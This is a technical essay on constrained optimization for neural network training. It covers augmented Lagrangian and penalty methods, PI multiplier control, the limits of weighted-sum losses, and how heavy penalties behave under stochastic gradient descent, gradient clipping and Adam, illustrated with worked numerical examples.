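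The factor of 100 is somewhat arbitrary. Conn, Gould and colleagues, in *Convergence Properties of an Augmented Lagrangian Algorithm for Optimization*, list a tenfold increase among the values used in LANCELOT. Their own algorithm gives separate weights to different groups of constraints, so it can update the multipliers of a nearly feasible group while raising the weight on another. Powell's original rule allowed multiplier updates only when every constraint was within the tolerance. Conn, Gould and colleagues also keep linear constraints out of the augmented Lagrangian, since specialized software can enforce those directly. Under their assumptions, they prove that the algorithm converges and that the weights that could cause trouble stay bounded.

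*Causal Representation Learning in Temporal Data via Single-Parent Decoding* (2024) applies the same idea to training a neural network. Training continues with the multiplier λ and the weight μ fixed until the loss on held-out data stops falling. Then λ changes by μ times the remaining violation, and μ rises by a constant factor if the violation is more than a chosen fraction of its previous value. Unlike LANCELOT, this method can change both in the same round.

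### If no feasible point exists

Suppose the constraints on u are contradictory, u = 0 and u = 1, and the objective is ½(u − 2)². With a fixed weight of 9 and both multipliers starting at zero, the first minimizer is u = 0.58 and later ones approach 0.5, halfway between the two required values. The multiplier for u = 0 then grows by about 4.5 in every round and the multiplier for u = 1 falls by the same amount, so neither converges.

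Under LANCELOT's rule, by contrast, the tolerance test soon fails every time because the combined violation can't fall below about 0.7. The weight then rises a hundredfold per round while the multipliers stay fixed. Conn and colleagues note that in this worst case the method essentially reduces to the quadratic penalty method. It then tends towards a stationary point of the squared violation, with the ill-conditioning that the multipliers were supposed to prevent.

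The same can happen when a feasible point exists but the algorithm gets stuck away from it. With the constraint u³ − 3u + 3 = 0, an algorithm that starts at u = 2 ends up near u = 1, where the violation is about 1. With μ = 9, the multiplier then grows by about 9 per round while u stays near 1. A steadily growing multiplier may therefore mean that the constraints conflict, the algorithm is stuck, or no finite multiplier exists.

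### Updating the multiplier at every gradient step

A neural network is too large to retrain to a minimum for every new multiplier. Platt and Barr, in *Constrained Differential Optimization* (1987), change the variables and the multiplier together. Their basic method follows the equations

dx/dt = −∇f − λ∇c and dλ/dt = c.

The method updates the variables by descent on the Lagrangian and the multiplier λ by ascent. The multiplier therefore adds up the violation over time and stops changing only when the violation is zero. Descent on both would fail because the Lagrangian is linear in λ, so letting λ grow without bound could lower it indefinitely.

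This accumulation causes oscillation. In the two-variable problem, the equations combine into

u″ + u′ + u = 0,

which describes a weight on a spring with some friction. Starting from u = 2 and λ = 0, the multiplier keeps growing as long as u is positive. It reaches about 2.6, above its correct value of 2, and pushes u past the constraint to about −0.33 before both settle.

The damping comes from the curvature of the objective. Platt and Barr add a quadratic penalty, which changes the equation to u″ + (1 + μ)u′ + u = 0. At μ = 1, the solution from the same start is u = 2e^(−t), which never crosses zero. Because the penalty is used here to damp the motion, its weight can be far smaller than that of a penalty that enforces the constraint alone.

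Too much damping is also a problem. At μ = 9, u drops quickly to about 0.2 but then takes roughly ten times as long to shrink as it does at μ = 1, unless the multiplier also changes faster.

The damping is essential if the objective has no upward curvature. Platt and Barr tested this on a decoding task, where the goal was to find the nearest matrix to a noisy input matrix, with a single 1 in every row and column and zeros elsewhere. The objective was linear, and the basic method oscillated without settling. A penalty with a weight of 0.2 stopped the oscillation for both 5 × 5 and 20 × 20 matrices, and any weight from 0.02 to 2 worked. For objectives that curve downwards, they cite a theorem that some finite weight gives positive damping near a constrained minimum. In the example with −5x², any weight above 10 is enough.

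### Proportional-integral control

Researchers who train networks under constraints today mostly use the ordinary Lagrangian without a quadratic term, and some of them reduce its oscillations by changing the multiplier update. They borrow the change from proportional-integral (PI) controllers, the devices that hold a furnace at a set temperature by responding to both the current error and the accumulated past error. If c_t is the violation at step t and η the multiplier's step size, the update is

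λ_{t+1} = λ_t + ηc_t + ω(c_t − c_{t−1}).

The last term slows the multiplier's growth when the violation is already falling. In the machine-learning literature this is called optimistic ascent.

*Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) proves that, for equality constraints, PI control is the augmented Lagrangian method with a weight of μ = ω. A gradient step on the augmented Lagrangian uses ∇f + (λ + μc_t)∇c, so it is a step on the ordinary Lagrangian with a multiplier of λ + μc_t. Here λ is η times the sum of past violations, and μc_t is proportional to the current violation. Adding up the PI updates gives a multiplier with the same two parts.

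For example, take μ = ω = 1, η = 0.1 and a step size of 0.1 in the two-variable problem, starting at u = 2. The augmented Lagrangian method starts with λ = 0, so its first step uses a multiplier of 0 + 2 = 2 and moves u to 1.8. It then raises λ to 0.18, so its second step uses a multiplier of 0.18 + 1.8 = 1.98. The PI method starts with a multiplier of 1.8 and updates it to 1.8 + 0.1 × 2 = 2 for the first step, then to 2 + 0.1 × 1.8 + (1.8 − 2) = 1.98 for the second. The gradients are therefore the same in both methods, so both visit the same points. This is also true with Adam or another first-order optimizer.

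The match holds only with a constant weight, suitably related starting multipliers, and exactly one optimizer step per multiplier update. With several steps per update, the PI method minimizes the ordinary Lagrangian with the multiplier held fixed. This function is a weighted sum of the objective and the constraint function, and it may curve downwards at the solution. Newton's method also breaks the match, because the ordinary and augmented Lagrangians have different Hessians even when their gradients agree.

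For inequalities, the methods clip the multiplier at different places and can take different paths. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove that they still converge locally to the same points if every active constraint has a positive multiplier. Under the usual conditions on constraint gradients and curvature, a large enough ω lets the methods reach every strict local solution with small enough step sizes.

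A very large ω also damps all oscillation but makes the iteration ill-conditioned, as a heavy penalty does. The ω required depends on the unknown solution, so they suggest raising it by the same rules used for μ. In a one-variable test, they minimized ½x² subject to eˣ = e and doubled ω whenever the violation fell too slowly. This reduced the multiplier's overshoot, and x reached 1 without passing it. The test illustrates the theory, but it is much simpler than a problem involving a large network.

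For the developer with one forbidden output, the program only has to store one more number, the multiplier, and update it from the violation it already computes for the loss. The developer no longer has to guess λ* in advance, but still has to choose a penalty weight and a step size for the multiplier.

### Guarantees for non-convex learning

In non-convex problems, the convergence results above guarantee at most a local solution, which may be worse than the best feasible point. Strong duality is a different type of result that compares global optimum values. For any multiplier λ ≥ 0, the minimum of the ordinary Lagrangian is a lower bound on the best feasible objective value. The best of these bounds usually equals that value in convex problems, but there can be a gap in non-convex ones. For example, consider minimizing −5x² + y² subject to x = 1, with x restricted to the range from −2 to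 2. The constrained minimum is −5, but the best bound over multipliers of either sign is −20. The augmented Lagrangian with λ = 10 and any μ above 10 has a minimum of exactly −5.

Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro (2025), in *AL-CoLe*, apply Rockafellar's theory of such gaps to machine learning. They minimize one expected loss subject to limits on others, and prove that the augmented Lagrangian closes the gap under four assumptions:

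- The objective is bounded below.
- The set of allowed parameters is closed.
- The model and its losses are continuous, and the losses are suitably bounded.
- The parameters that nearly satisfy the constraints and have an objective value below some level above the optimum form a closed and bounded set.

The last assumption is more restrictive than it looks. Many networks use units that output max(0, z) for an input z. Multiplying the weights and biases that feed such a unit by 1,000 and dividing its outgoing weights by 1,000 leaves the network's output unchanged. The set of good parameters is therefore unbounded unless the developer restricts their size.

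Even with strong duality, the best multipliers can be infinite. To rule this out, Boero and colleagues also assume twice-differentiable functions, linearly independent gradients of the active constraints, and upward curvature of the Lagrangian along those constraints. Networks with units of the form max(0, z) can violate the first assumption because these units are not differentiable at zero. The curvature condition will often fail too, because many large networks have directions in which their parameters can change without affecting the loss.

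They also bound the error from using finite data, under the further assumption that average losses on the training sample are uniformly close to the expected losses. With high probability, the exact solution of the training problem exceeds each limit by no more than the sampling error, and its objective is close to the best possible. Both errors vanish as the sample grows, whereas earlier guarantees for the ordinary Lagrangian allowed an error in the objective that more data could not remove. The bound on the objective is looser when the multipliers are large.

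The guarantee applies to averages. If a developer limits the average probability of the forbidden output to one in a million, a model can meet the limit even while producing that output with certainty for one prompt in a million.

For the algorithm to converge, each minimization must come close to the global minimum, with an error that shrinks to zero over successive minimizations. An ordinary training run can't guarantee this, and for a neural network, usually nobody can verify it.

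Boero and colleagues tested the method on COMPAS, a dataset about whether defendants reoffend. They limited how much a classifier's predictions for individual people could shift, on average, when the recorded gender or race changed, and used the same settings for the ordinary and augmented Lagrangians. With the augmented Lagrangian, the multipliers oscillated less and the final model was slightly more accurate. Changing the recorded gender altered 1.5 per cent of that model's predictions, compared with 7.6 per cent for the ordinary Lagrangian. Choosing at random among models saved during the ordinary run gave similar results, but a developer would have to store and deploy many models instead of one.

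## Is a weighted sum of losses a penalty method?

The developer's original loss is the task loss plus a million times the probability of the forbidden output. A loss of this form, f(x) + wg(x) with a fixed weight w, is a weighted sum. Because the developer's loss has no threshold, it penalizes the whole probability, including the part the developer would accept, whereas the penalties in the previous sections apply only to constraint violations.

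Kervadec, Dolz and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Deep Networks*, define a penalty as a function that is zero exactly when the constraint holds. Its gradient is then zero too, so it stops driving g(x) lower once g(x) ≤ ε. A weighted sum adds the term w g(x), which keeps driving g(x) lower even after the constraint is met. Writing the term as w(g(x) − ε) doesn't change this, because the constant wε does not move the minimizer.

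In the two-variable problem with the constraint u ≤ 0, the weighted sum is ½(u − 2)² + ½(v − 1)² + wu, and its minimizer is u = 2 − w, v = 1.

| Weight | u with a hinge penalty | u with a weighted sum | Objective with a weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 0 | −998 | 500,000 |

The two methods have the same minimizer for weights up to the multiplier, λ* = 2. Above that, the hinge penalty's minimizer stays at the constrained solution, while the weighted sum's moves further into the feasible region as the weight grows, which worsens the objective. Because the term wu adds no curvature, gradient descent can reach the weighted sum's minimizer in one step at any weight, even when that minimizer is too far from the constrained solution to be useful.

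A probability is never negative, so a hinge at zero leaves it unchanged. The developer's loss is therefore a hinge penalty for the constraint that the probability be exactly zero. No parameters meet that constraint, because the usual output layer of a language model gives every output a positive probability. With a weight of a million, cutting the probability from one in a million to one in a billion lowers the penalty term by almost 1, so it lowers the total loss even if the task loss rises by 0.9. A hinge penalty with a threshold of one in a million would be zero at both probabilities.

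Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien argue in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (2025) that fixed weighted sums are often the wrong default for non-negotiable requirements, but they exempt classical penalty methods from this criticism. Other researchers do not always distinguish fixed weighted sums from penalty methods. For example, *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026) cites Ramirez et al.'s complaint about tuning weights when discussing hinge-type penalties, which it describes as the default way to enforce constraints in deep learning.

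### The convex case

If the objective and the constraint function are both convex and a multiplier λ* exists, the constrained solution also minimizes f + λ*g. The proof of the exactness theorem relied on this fact. Statisticians also rely on it in ridge regression, where they can either limit the size of the coefficients or add a multiple of that size to the error. *Saliency-Aware Regularized Quantization Calibration for Large Language Models* (2026) uses this example.

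The weight has to equal the multiplier, which depends on the threshold. In the two-variable problem, the constraint u ≤ 0 needs a weight of 2 and u ≤ 1 needs a weight of 1. Even the right weight may not single out the solution. In the problem of minimizing −x subject to x ≤ 1, with x between 0 and 2, the multiplier is 1, and at that weight the sum −x + x is zero everywhere. Any smaller weight gives x = 2 and any larger one gives x = 0, whereas a hinge penalty with any weight above 1 gives x = 1.

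*Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning language models, replaces convexity with the weaker assumption that f + λ*(g − ε) is never below the best feasible objective value. The two losses still differ in the same way under this assumption.

H. Everett's *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* (1963) gives a guarantee that needs neither assumption. If a point minimizes f + wg for some w ≥ 0, it has the lowest objective of all points whose g is no larger than its own. The argument is the same as for the quadratic penalty, and again the developer must run the minimization to learn which constrained problem the weight solves. Brooks and Geoffrion's *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming* (1966) adds that for many practical problems no weight leads to the desired limit.

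### A problem that no weight solves

Ramirez and colleagues give a one-variable example of this failure:

minimize cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε, with x between 0 and π/2.

This example is adapted from a blog post by Degrave and Korshunova, *Why are machine learning algorithms hard to tune?* The objective, cos x, falls as x increases, so for ε = 0.5 the solution is the largest feasible point, x = π/6, where the objective is about 0.866.

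The weighted sum is cos x + w sin x. Its second derivative, −cos x − w sin x, is negative, so the function curves downwards and its minimum must be at an end of the interval. It equals 1 at x = 0 and w at x = π/2. This leaves two possible outcomes, apart from a tie at w = 1:

- If w is below 1, the minimizer is π/2, where sin x = 1 and the violation is as large as it can be.
- If w is above 1, the minimizer is 0, which is feasible but has the worst possible objective value, 1.

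Setting w to the multiplier, 0.577, doesn't help. The weighted sum then has zero gradient at π/6, but that point is its maximum, with a value of 1.155.

A plot of sin x against cos x shows the reason. The achievable pairs form a quarter circle that bulges away from the origin. Minimizing a weighted sum means moving a straight line towards the origin until it is about to leave the curve, and the last point it touches is always one of the ends. Das and Dennis (1997) studied this kind of difficulty in problems with several objectives in *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) proves that weighted sums can miss some of the best trade-offs even in two-layer linear networks.

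A hinge penalty does solve the cosine problem. With ε = 0.5 and any weight μ above 1.73, the minimizer of cos x + μ max(0, sin x − 0.5) is exactly π/6. Between 0.577 and 1.73, π/6 is only a local minimizer. Gradient descent can still fail from a bad start. At μ = 10, for example, it moves towards π/2 if it starts beyond x = 1.47.

Adjusting the weight during training is not enough alone, because the ordinary Lagrangian curves downwards here for every multiplier. When Ramirez and colleagues used plain multiplier updates, x either oscillated or stopped at an end of the interval. With the damped PI updates that match an augmented Lagrangian, x reached the solution at every threshold they tested.

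Brooks and Geoffrion mention that choosing at random between solutions can also fill the gap. Picking 0 and π/2 with equal probability gives an average sin x of 0.5, which meets the limit, and an average objective of 0.5, which is better than 0.866. But half of the choices violate the limit as much as possible, so this doesn't help a developer who needs one model that meets it.

### Twenty weights and a 70 per cent target

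Ramirez and colleagues also compared the methods on a small classification task. They trained a linear classifier on 400 points in the plane, half in each class. The constraint required the average predicted probability of class 0 to be at least 70 per cent. Without this constraint, the average was 50 per cent and the classifier was right on 99.75 per cent of the points, so enforcing it was bound to reduce accuracy.

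They tried 20 weights for the weighted sum, namely zero and 19 values from 0.0001 to 100. They then used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for a Lagrange multiplier. Some of the results were:

| Weight or step size | Class 0 probability, weighted sum | Accuracy, weighted sum | Class 0 probability, multiplier | Accuracy, multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 50.0% | 99.75% | 59.6% | 96.25% |
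| 0.01 | 50.0% | 99.75% | 70.0% | 84.25% |
| 1 | 54.2% | 99.5% | 70.0% | 84.25% |
| 2.15 | 75.0% | 74.0% | 70.0% | 84.25% |
| 4.6 | 88.9% | 50.25% | 70.0% | 84.25% |
| 100 | 99.5% | 50.0% | 70.0% | 84.25% |

No weight came within a percentage point of the target. The closest feasible result, at a weight of 2.15, had an accuracy of 74 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for the multiplier method. The multiplier method reached the target with 15 of the 20 step sizes. It missed the target with the five smallest, one of which was zero, because the multiplier grew too slowly.

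The multiplier settled at 1.83, between the tested weights of 1 and 2.15. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer sweep may well find a weight in this gap that works. So the experiment, unlike the cosine problem, is evidence only that the useful range of weights is narrow. The experiment did not include a hinge penalty. If the exactness theorem's curvature condition holds here, a hinge penalty has a local minimizer at the 70 per cent solution for every weight above 1.83, including six of the 20 tested. At the larger weights, however, gradient descent with a fixed step would jump back and forth across the limit.

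### Seven training runs for one sparsity level

Finding a suitable weight takes more computation when every trial requires training a network. In *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization*, Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues (2022) trained networks with gates that can switch off parts of the model. They added the density (the proportion of gates that remain active), multiplied by a weight, to the loss of ResNet18, an image classifier. As the weight increased, the final density stayed above 80 per cent over several orders of magnitude, then suddenly fell below 40 per cent.

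On a smaller network that recognizes handwritten digits, they searched for a weight that gave a density of 50 per cent, and needed at least six complete training runs to get within one percentage point. Ramirez and colleagues repeated the search and needed seven:

| Run | Weight | Density |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 84.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 25.3% |
| 3 | 0.0316 | 68.1% |
| 4 | 0.178 | 54.2% |
| 5 | 0.422 | 39.0% |
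| 6 | 0.274 | 46.9% |
| 7 | 0.221 | 50.5% |

A suitable weight exists here, but finding it takes repeated runs, whereas a constrained method can reach the target in one. Ramirez and colleagues say that the sparsest model lost performance because it went too far below the limit, but its training accuracy was 99.97 per cent, the same as the densest model's.

The search is harder with several constraints because the developer must choose the weights jointly. Gallego-Posada and colleagues set a separate density limit for each of 48 layers in a larger classifier, ResNet50. With a multiplier for each limit, the overall density ended within 1.5 percentage points of targets from 30 to 90 per cent. They reset each multiplier to zero as soon as its constraint held, to limit the overshoot that accumulated violations cause.

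### The case for fixed weights

Ramirez and colleagues accept a fixed weight for a soft preference, such as keeping parameters small, where no particular threshold matters. They object to using one for a requirement. Lowering the weight on unsafe responses to make a model more helpful can look like ordinary tuning, but it relaxes the requirement just as raising a stated limit would.

Fixed weights are also simple, since they need no multipliers and work with any standard training program. But they save little computation. In timing tests by Ramirez and colleagues, the multiplier method took about 5 per cent longer per run on the classification task and under 2 per cent longer on the sparsity task.

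Often a fixed weight does well enough. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) points out that in convex problems no algorithm can beat a well-chosen weighted sum trained to convergence. For quadratic penalties, *Lagrange multipliers in Maximum likelihood estimations and Least squares problems with Constraints* (2026) suggests that moderate weights work well when the true multipliers are small, which fits the rule that the violation is about λ*/μ. But choosing the right order of magnitude can be critical. In *Sample-wise Constrained Learning via a Sequential Penalty Approach* (2026), changing a fixed weight by a factor of ten greatly altered the trained model.

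Constrained training may oscillate or diverge, particularly when each step estimates the constraint from a small batch of examples. Kervadec and colleagues cite two earlier studies, on image segmentation and human pose estimation, in which simple quadratic penalties gave better results than Lagrangian methods. This is a serious point against multipliers, but it does not support weighted sums, because a quadratic penalty, unlike a weighted loss, applies only when the constraint is violated.

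If a penalty is zero whenever its constraint is met, training may swing between conflicting constraints. When a network meets one constraint but not the other, the penalty on the first has no gradient, so a step towards meeting the second can break the first. Kervadec and colleagues propose a modified logarithmic barrier whose gradient still pushes the network away from the boundary when it is close to breaking a constraint. Unlike an ordinary barrier, it doesn't need a feasible starting point.

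Whichever of these losses is used, the model may still violate the requirement on new data. *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* describes a network that had to learn an increasing function, with a penalty that checked the slope only at a fixed grid of points. The penalty fell to zero, but the function still decreased between some of the points.

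## What does a heavy penalty do to stochastic gradient descent and Adam?

In the earlier examples, gradient descent used the exact gradient of the whole loss and moved by a fixed multiple of it. Programs that train neural networks usually estimate the gradient from a small batch of training examples, a method called stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and many shorten the gradient if it is very long. Most then pass the gradient to Adam, which scales the step for each parameter separately. *FlexGrad* (2026) describes Adam and its variant AdamW as "overwhelmingly used in practice".

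### The step-size limit in neural networks

If networks behaved like quadratic functions, a heavy penalty would make training diverge at any ordinary step size, because the largest stable step size, 2 divided by the largest curvature, would be tiny.

In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers and a small language model with gradients from the full training set, and tracked the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. It tended to rise until it reached the limit of 2/s, and then stayed at or slightly above it. In one run with step size s = 0.01, the limit was 200. Once the curvature passed it, the parameters oscillated more and more widely along the direction of highest curvature, as they would on a quadratic, and about 215 steps later the loss jumped. But training did not diverge, and the loss kept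 falling unevenly while the curvature stayed close to the limit.

Step sizes small enough to stay within the stability limit were impractical. For one image classifier, the curvature rose from 6.3 to about 2,228 when the steps were very small, so a stable step size would have had to be below 0.0009. Training would then have taken at least 16,600 steps, compared with 329 at a step size of 0.16.

### What this implies for a penalty's curvature

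Training can settle at the edge of stability only if the curvature varies with the parameters. In the two-variable problem the curvature is 1 + μ everywhere, so there is no flatter region to move to. In a network, a quadratic penalty adds a curvature of about μ‖∇c‖² across the constraint, and ∇c depends on the parameters. Oscillation can therefore push training towards regions where ∇c is smaller. With a penalty weight of a million and a step size of 0.001, ‖∇c‖² would have to fall to about 0.002 for training to settle.

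If the step size is too large for the penalty weight μ, gradient descent may be unable to settle at any point that satisfies the constraint. Suppose the constraint is ab = 1, as in a two-layer network with one weight per layer whose output must be 1. The penalty's curvature at a feasible point is μ(a² + b²), which is about 100μ at (10, 0.1) and 2μ at (1, 1). It is never less than 2μ. With a step size of 0.5/μ, gradient descent can settle at (1, 1) but not at (10, 0.1). With a step size above 1/μ, it cannot settle anywhere on the constraint.

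The experiments also did not include a heavy penalty. The curvature mostly started low and rose gradually, whereas adding a penalty with a weight of a million to a trained model can put the curvature far above the limit at the first step. Cohen and colleagues cite earlier work by Lewkowycz and colleagues in which training that started above the limit sometimes jumped to a flatter region instead of diverging. So exceeding the limit of 2/s doesn't necessarily make training with a heavy penalty fail, but these experiments don't show that it will succeed, or that the model will still do its task well in the flatter region.

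With SGD, the largest curvature does not always settle at a fixed value, although large steps and small batches both tend to lower it.

### Rare, large gradients

Suppose one training example in 1,000 violates the constraint and each batch holds 32 examples. About 97 per cent of batches (0.999³²) will then contain no violation, and their loss will be the task loss alone.

Suppose one example in 1,000 violates the constraint, and the penalty's gradient on each such example equals the penalty weight, μ. The average over the whole dataset is then 0.001μ, but a batch of 32 with one violating example gives μ/32, about 31 times the average. With a weight of a million, the penalty's gradient is 0 on most steps and at least 31,250 on about one step in 32.

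With the parameters fixed, the standard deviation of this gradient is about 0.0056μ, so its variance grows as μ². If the penalty weight μ rises tenfold, the batch must be 100 times as large to keep the noise at the same level.

The noise also lowers the step-size limit. In the two-variable problem, suppose the penalty applies to only one example in 1,000, at 1,000 times the usual weight, so that the average loss stays the same. With μ = 999 and the exact gradient, a step size of 0.001 takes u to its minimizing value in one step. With batches of 32, most steps barely change u, but a batch with one penalty example multiplies it by about −30, and u diverges. To keep the mean square of u from growing, the step size must be below about 0.06/μ, compared with 2/μ for the exact gradient.

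A developer who can identify the violating examples in advance can avoid much of this noise by putting one in every batch and reducing its weight to offset the more frequent sampling. This keeps the average gradient the same but removes the long gaps and sudden jumps.

### Gradient clipping

Clipping limits the damage from a very large gradient. *High Probability Convergence of Clipped-SGD Under Heavy-tailed Noise* (2023) gives the usual formula, which multiplies the gradient g by

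min(1, C/‖g‖),

where C is a chosen threshold. The result is never longer than C, so no step is longer than sC. Once the penalty's gradient exceeds C, increasing μ doesn't lengthen the step. It only turns the step further towards the penalty's direction, which leaves less of the task gradient from that batch.

Clipping can also change where training ends up. One example is the two-variable problem with the same batches of 32, a threshold of C = 1 and v already at 1. In 97 per cent of batches, the objective moves u towards 2 by s(2 − u), or by s if u is below 1. In the other 3 per cent, the clipped penalty moves it back by s. These movements balance at u ≈ 1.97 for every large μ, although the minimizer of the average loss is 2/(1 + μ). The penalty has almost no effect because it acts in so few batches and clipping limits its strength to 1. The threshold would have to be above about 61 to hold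 u near zero.

*Revisiting Gradient Clipping* (2023) proves that this kind of bias is a general problem for clipped SGD. When gradients are noisy, the method can settle some distance from any stationary point, and in the worst case raising the clipping threshold reduces the error without eliminating it. Clipping exact gradients affects only the speed of convergence at the start.

More recent guarantees depend on conditions that a heavy penalty makes hard to meet. *Almost Sure Convergence Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Methods with Clipping* (2026) shows that the average clipped step is still a descent direction if the noise is bounded and the clipping threshold is large enough relative to the noise. A larger μ increases the noise, so the threshold generally has to be higher.

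*Avoiding Bias in Clipped SGD for Overparameterized Models under Generalized Smoothness* (2026) proves convergence for convex problems in which the noise disappears wherever the full gradient is zero. If the penalty conflicts with the task, their gradients cancel only on average at such points, so the noise remains. The theorem also requires a batch size of at least 36(ρ − 1), where ρ bounds the mean squared gradient divided by the square of the mean gradient. For a penalty that appears in one example in 1,000, ρ is about 1,000, so each batch needs at least about 36,000 examples.

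### Adam and the scale of the loss

Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced the algorithm. For each parameter it keeps a running average m of the gradient g and a running average q of the squared gradient. With the default settings, the updates are

m ← 0.9m + 0.1g and q ← 0.999q + 0.001g².

Adam then subtracts s·m/(√q + ε) from the parameter, where the default step size s is 0.001 and ε is 10⁻⁸. It also corrects both averages early in training, because they start at zero.

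Multiplying the whole loss by a million multiplies both m and √q by a million, so the factor cancels in Adam's step unless the gradients are so small that ε matters. Training on f + 1,000,000g is therefore almost the same as training on 0.000001f + g, which puts a tiny weight on the task. If the penalty already dominates a parameter's gradient in every batch, a larger weight hardly changes that parameter's steps.

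This cancellation fixes the ill-conditioning of the two-variable problem. The derivative with respect to u is (1 + μ) times the distance from u to its minimizing value. The factor (1 + μ) cancels, so u approaches that value at nearly the same speed for every large μ, and v moves independently. With exact gradients and the default settings, Adam needs a few thousand steps from (2, 0), whereas plain gradient descent needs millions at the largest weight.

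### Adam at the edge of stability

Adam's stability limit applies to the Hessian after each parameter's axis is rescaled to match Adam's steps. For step size s, the limit is 38/s instead of gradient descent's 2/s because Adam averages recent gradients. In *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) found that the rescaled curvature typically settled at about 38/s during full-batch training and stayed lower with smaller batches.

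The unscaled curvature often kept rising. When the parameters began to oscillate along a steep direction, the gradients grew, which increased √q and shortened the steps until the oscillation stopped. Adam can therefore enter steep valleys, like those a heavy penalty creates, where plain gradient descent would be unstable at the same step size. Sometimes the training loss jumps suddenly, which *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) attributes to the same instability.

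The oscillation also limits how precisely Adam can meet a constraint. Fong and Yang (2026), in *Adam at the Edge of Stability*, analyse quadratic functions and find a cycle in which a variable jumps back and forth across the minimum by the same amount at every step. For one variable with the default averaging parameters, their formula gives a distance from the minimum of 0.026s, where s is the step size. This distance does not depend on the curvature if ε is negligible, so at the default step size u can keep missing its minimizing value by 0.000026 at any weight. Once μ exceeds about 76,000, this error is larger than the violation at the minimizer, 2/(1 + μ), and reducing the step size improves constraint satisfaction more than increasing the weight does.

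Averaging successive parameter values also helps, because the errors on opposite sides cancel. Fong and Yang saw gradients repeatedly reverse direction in several types of network, including the language model GPT-2 medium, and found that averaging often gave a lower loss.

### How one large gradient affects later steps

Rare penalty gradients have a more lasting effect on Adam than on SGD. Suppose a parameter's task gradient is about 1, and one batch adds a penalty gradient of μ/32. The table shows how far this penalty gradient moves the parameter in total when s = 0.001. The Adam column includes movement from later steps in which the gradient still contributes to m.

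| Penalty weight μ | Penalty gradient | Movement with SGD | With SGD clipped at C = 1 | With Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 31 | 0.031 | 0.001 | 0.022 |
| 10,000 | 312 | 0.31 | 0.001 | 0.032 |
| 1,000,000 | 31,250 | 31 | 0.001 | 0.032 |

At the largest penalty weight, √q rises from 1 to about 990, so later steps that follow the task gradient are about a thousandth of their normal size. The average q loses only 0.1 per cent per step, so it takes about 700 steps to halve and nearly 14,000 to return close to its old level.

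*SPAM* (2025) simulated a milder case, with a single gradient spike of size 10. The average gradient recovered in about 50 steps, but the effect on the average squared gradient lasted more than 200 steps. Setting such spikes to zero improved the training of language models, but if the spikes come from a rare penalty, this would also remove the penalty.

When one example in 1,000 violates the constraint, a penalty gradient arrives about every 32 steps, which is too often for q, Adam's running average of squared gradients, to decay to its normal size. With a penalty weight of a million, √q stays near 5,700, so every parameter that the penalty affects follows the task gradient thousands of times more slowly than normal. But because √q hardly changes between steps, the task and the penalty keep roughly the right relative influence.

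They lose that balance if the large gradients are further apart than the memory of q. *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019) gives an example with a variable x between −1 and 1, whose gradient is 1,010 with probability 0.01 and −10 otherwise. The average gradient is 0.2, so the average loss is lowest at x = −1. With a factor of 0.99 instead of 0.999 in the update of q, Adam moved x to 1, where the average loss is highest. This happens because each large gradient increases the √q that divides it, while many of the small gradients are divided by a √q that has already shrunk.

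A longer memory helps, but Reddi and colleagues prove that similar examples exist for any fixed settings that meet a mild condition. Their alternative, AMSGrad, divides by the largest √q so far and reached x = −1 in the test. With a penalty weight of a million, though, this rule would permanently shorten later steps.

*DP-MicroAdam* (2025) notes that Adam remains stable in practice despite such examples. Ordinary training losses rarely combine gradients of such different sizes, but a heavy penalty on a rare violation does. Suppose one example in a million violates the constraint, so a penalty gradient appears about every 31,000 steps. If μ is a million, the penalty gradient averages 1 per step, which would cancel a constant task gradient of −1. But Adam moves the parameter only about 32s in the penalty's direction, then almost 19,000s in the task's direction before the next violation. Increasing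 μ tenfold reduces the movement in the task's direction to about 14,000s but does not increase the movement in the penalty's direction.

### Constraints that involve several parameters

Adam corrected the ill-conditioning in the two-variable problem because the constraint u = 0 involves only one of the variables. If the constraint is instead (u + v)/√2 = 0, the penalized Hessian has 1 + μ/2 on the diagonal and μ/2 off it. The curvatures are still 1 + μ across the constraint and 1 along it, but the steep and shallow directions now involve u and v equally, so scaling each variable separately cannot even out the curvatures.

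*Loss Landscape Features That Make Adam Stall* (Podorozhny, 2026) works through the same comparison. When the steep direction lies along an axis, dividing by the diagonal entries reduces the condition number κ to 1. After a 45-degree rotation, the same operation leaves κ at 1 + μ. A theorem by van der Sluis, which Podorozhny cites, implies that no other scaling of the axes could reduce κ by more than half in this two-variable case.

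The stability limit gives an estimate of the delay. If the rescaled curvature across the constraint stays at or below 38/s, each step removes at most about 38/(1 + μ) of the error along the constraint. With μ = 999,999, reducing that error a thousandfold takes about 180,000 steps, compared with a few thousand when the constraint was u = 0.

The probability that a network produces a forbidden output depends on many parameters. Suppose there are a billion, the curvature is 1 in every direction before the penalty, and the constraint gradient has length 1 and is spread equally over all the parameters. A penalty with a weight of a million raises each diagonal entry of the Hessian from 1 to only 1.001, but it raises the largest curvature to 1,000,001. By symmetry, scaling individual parameters cannot improve the condition number.

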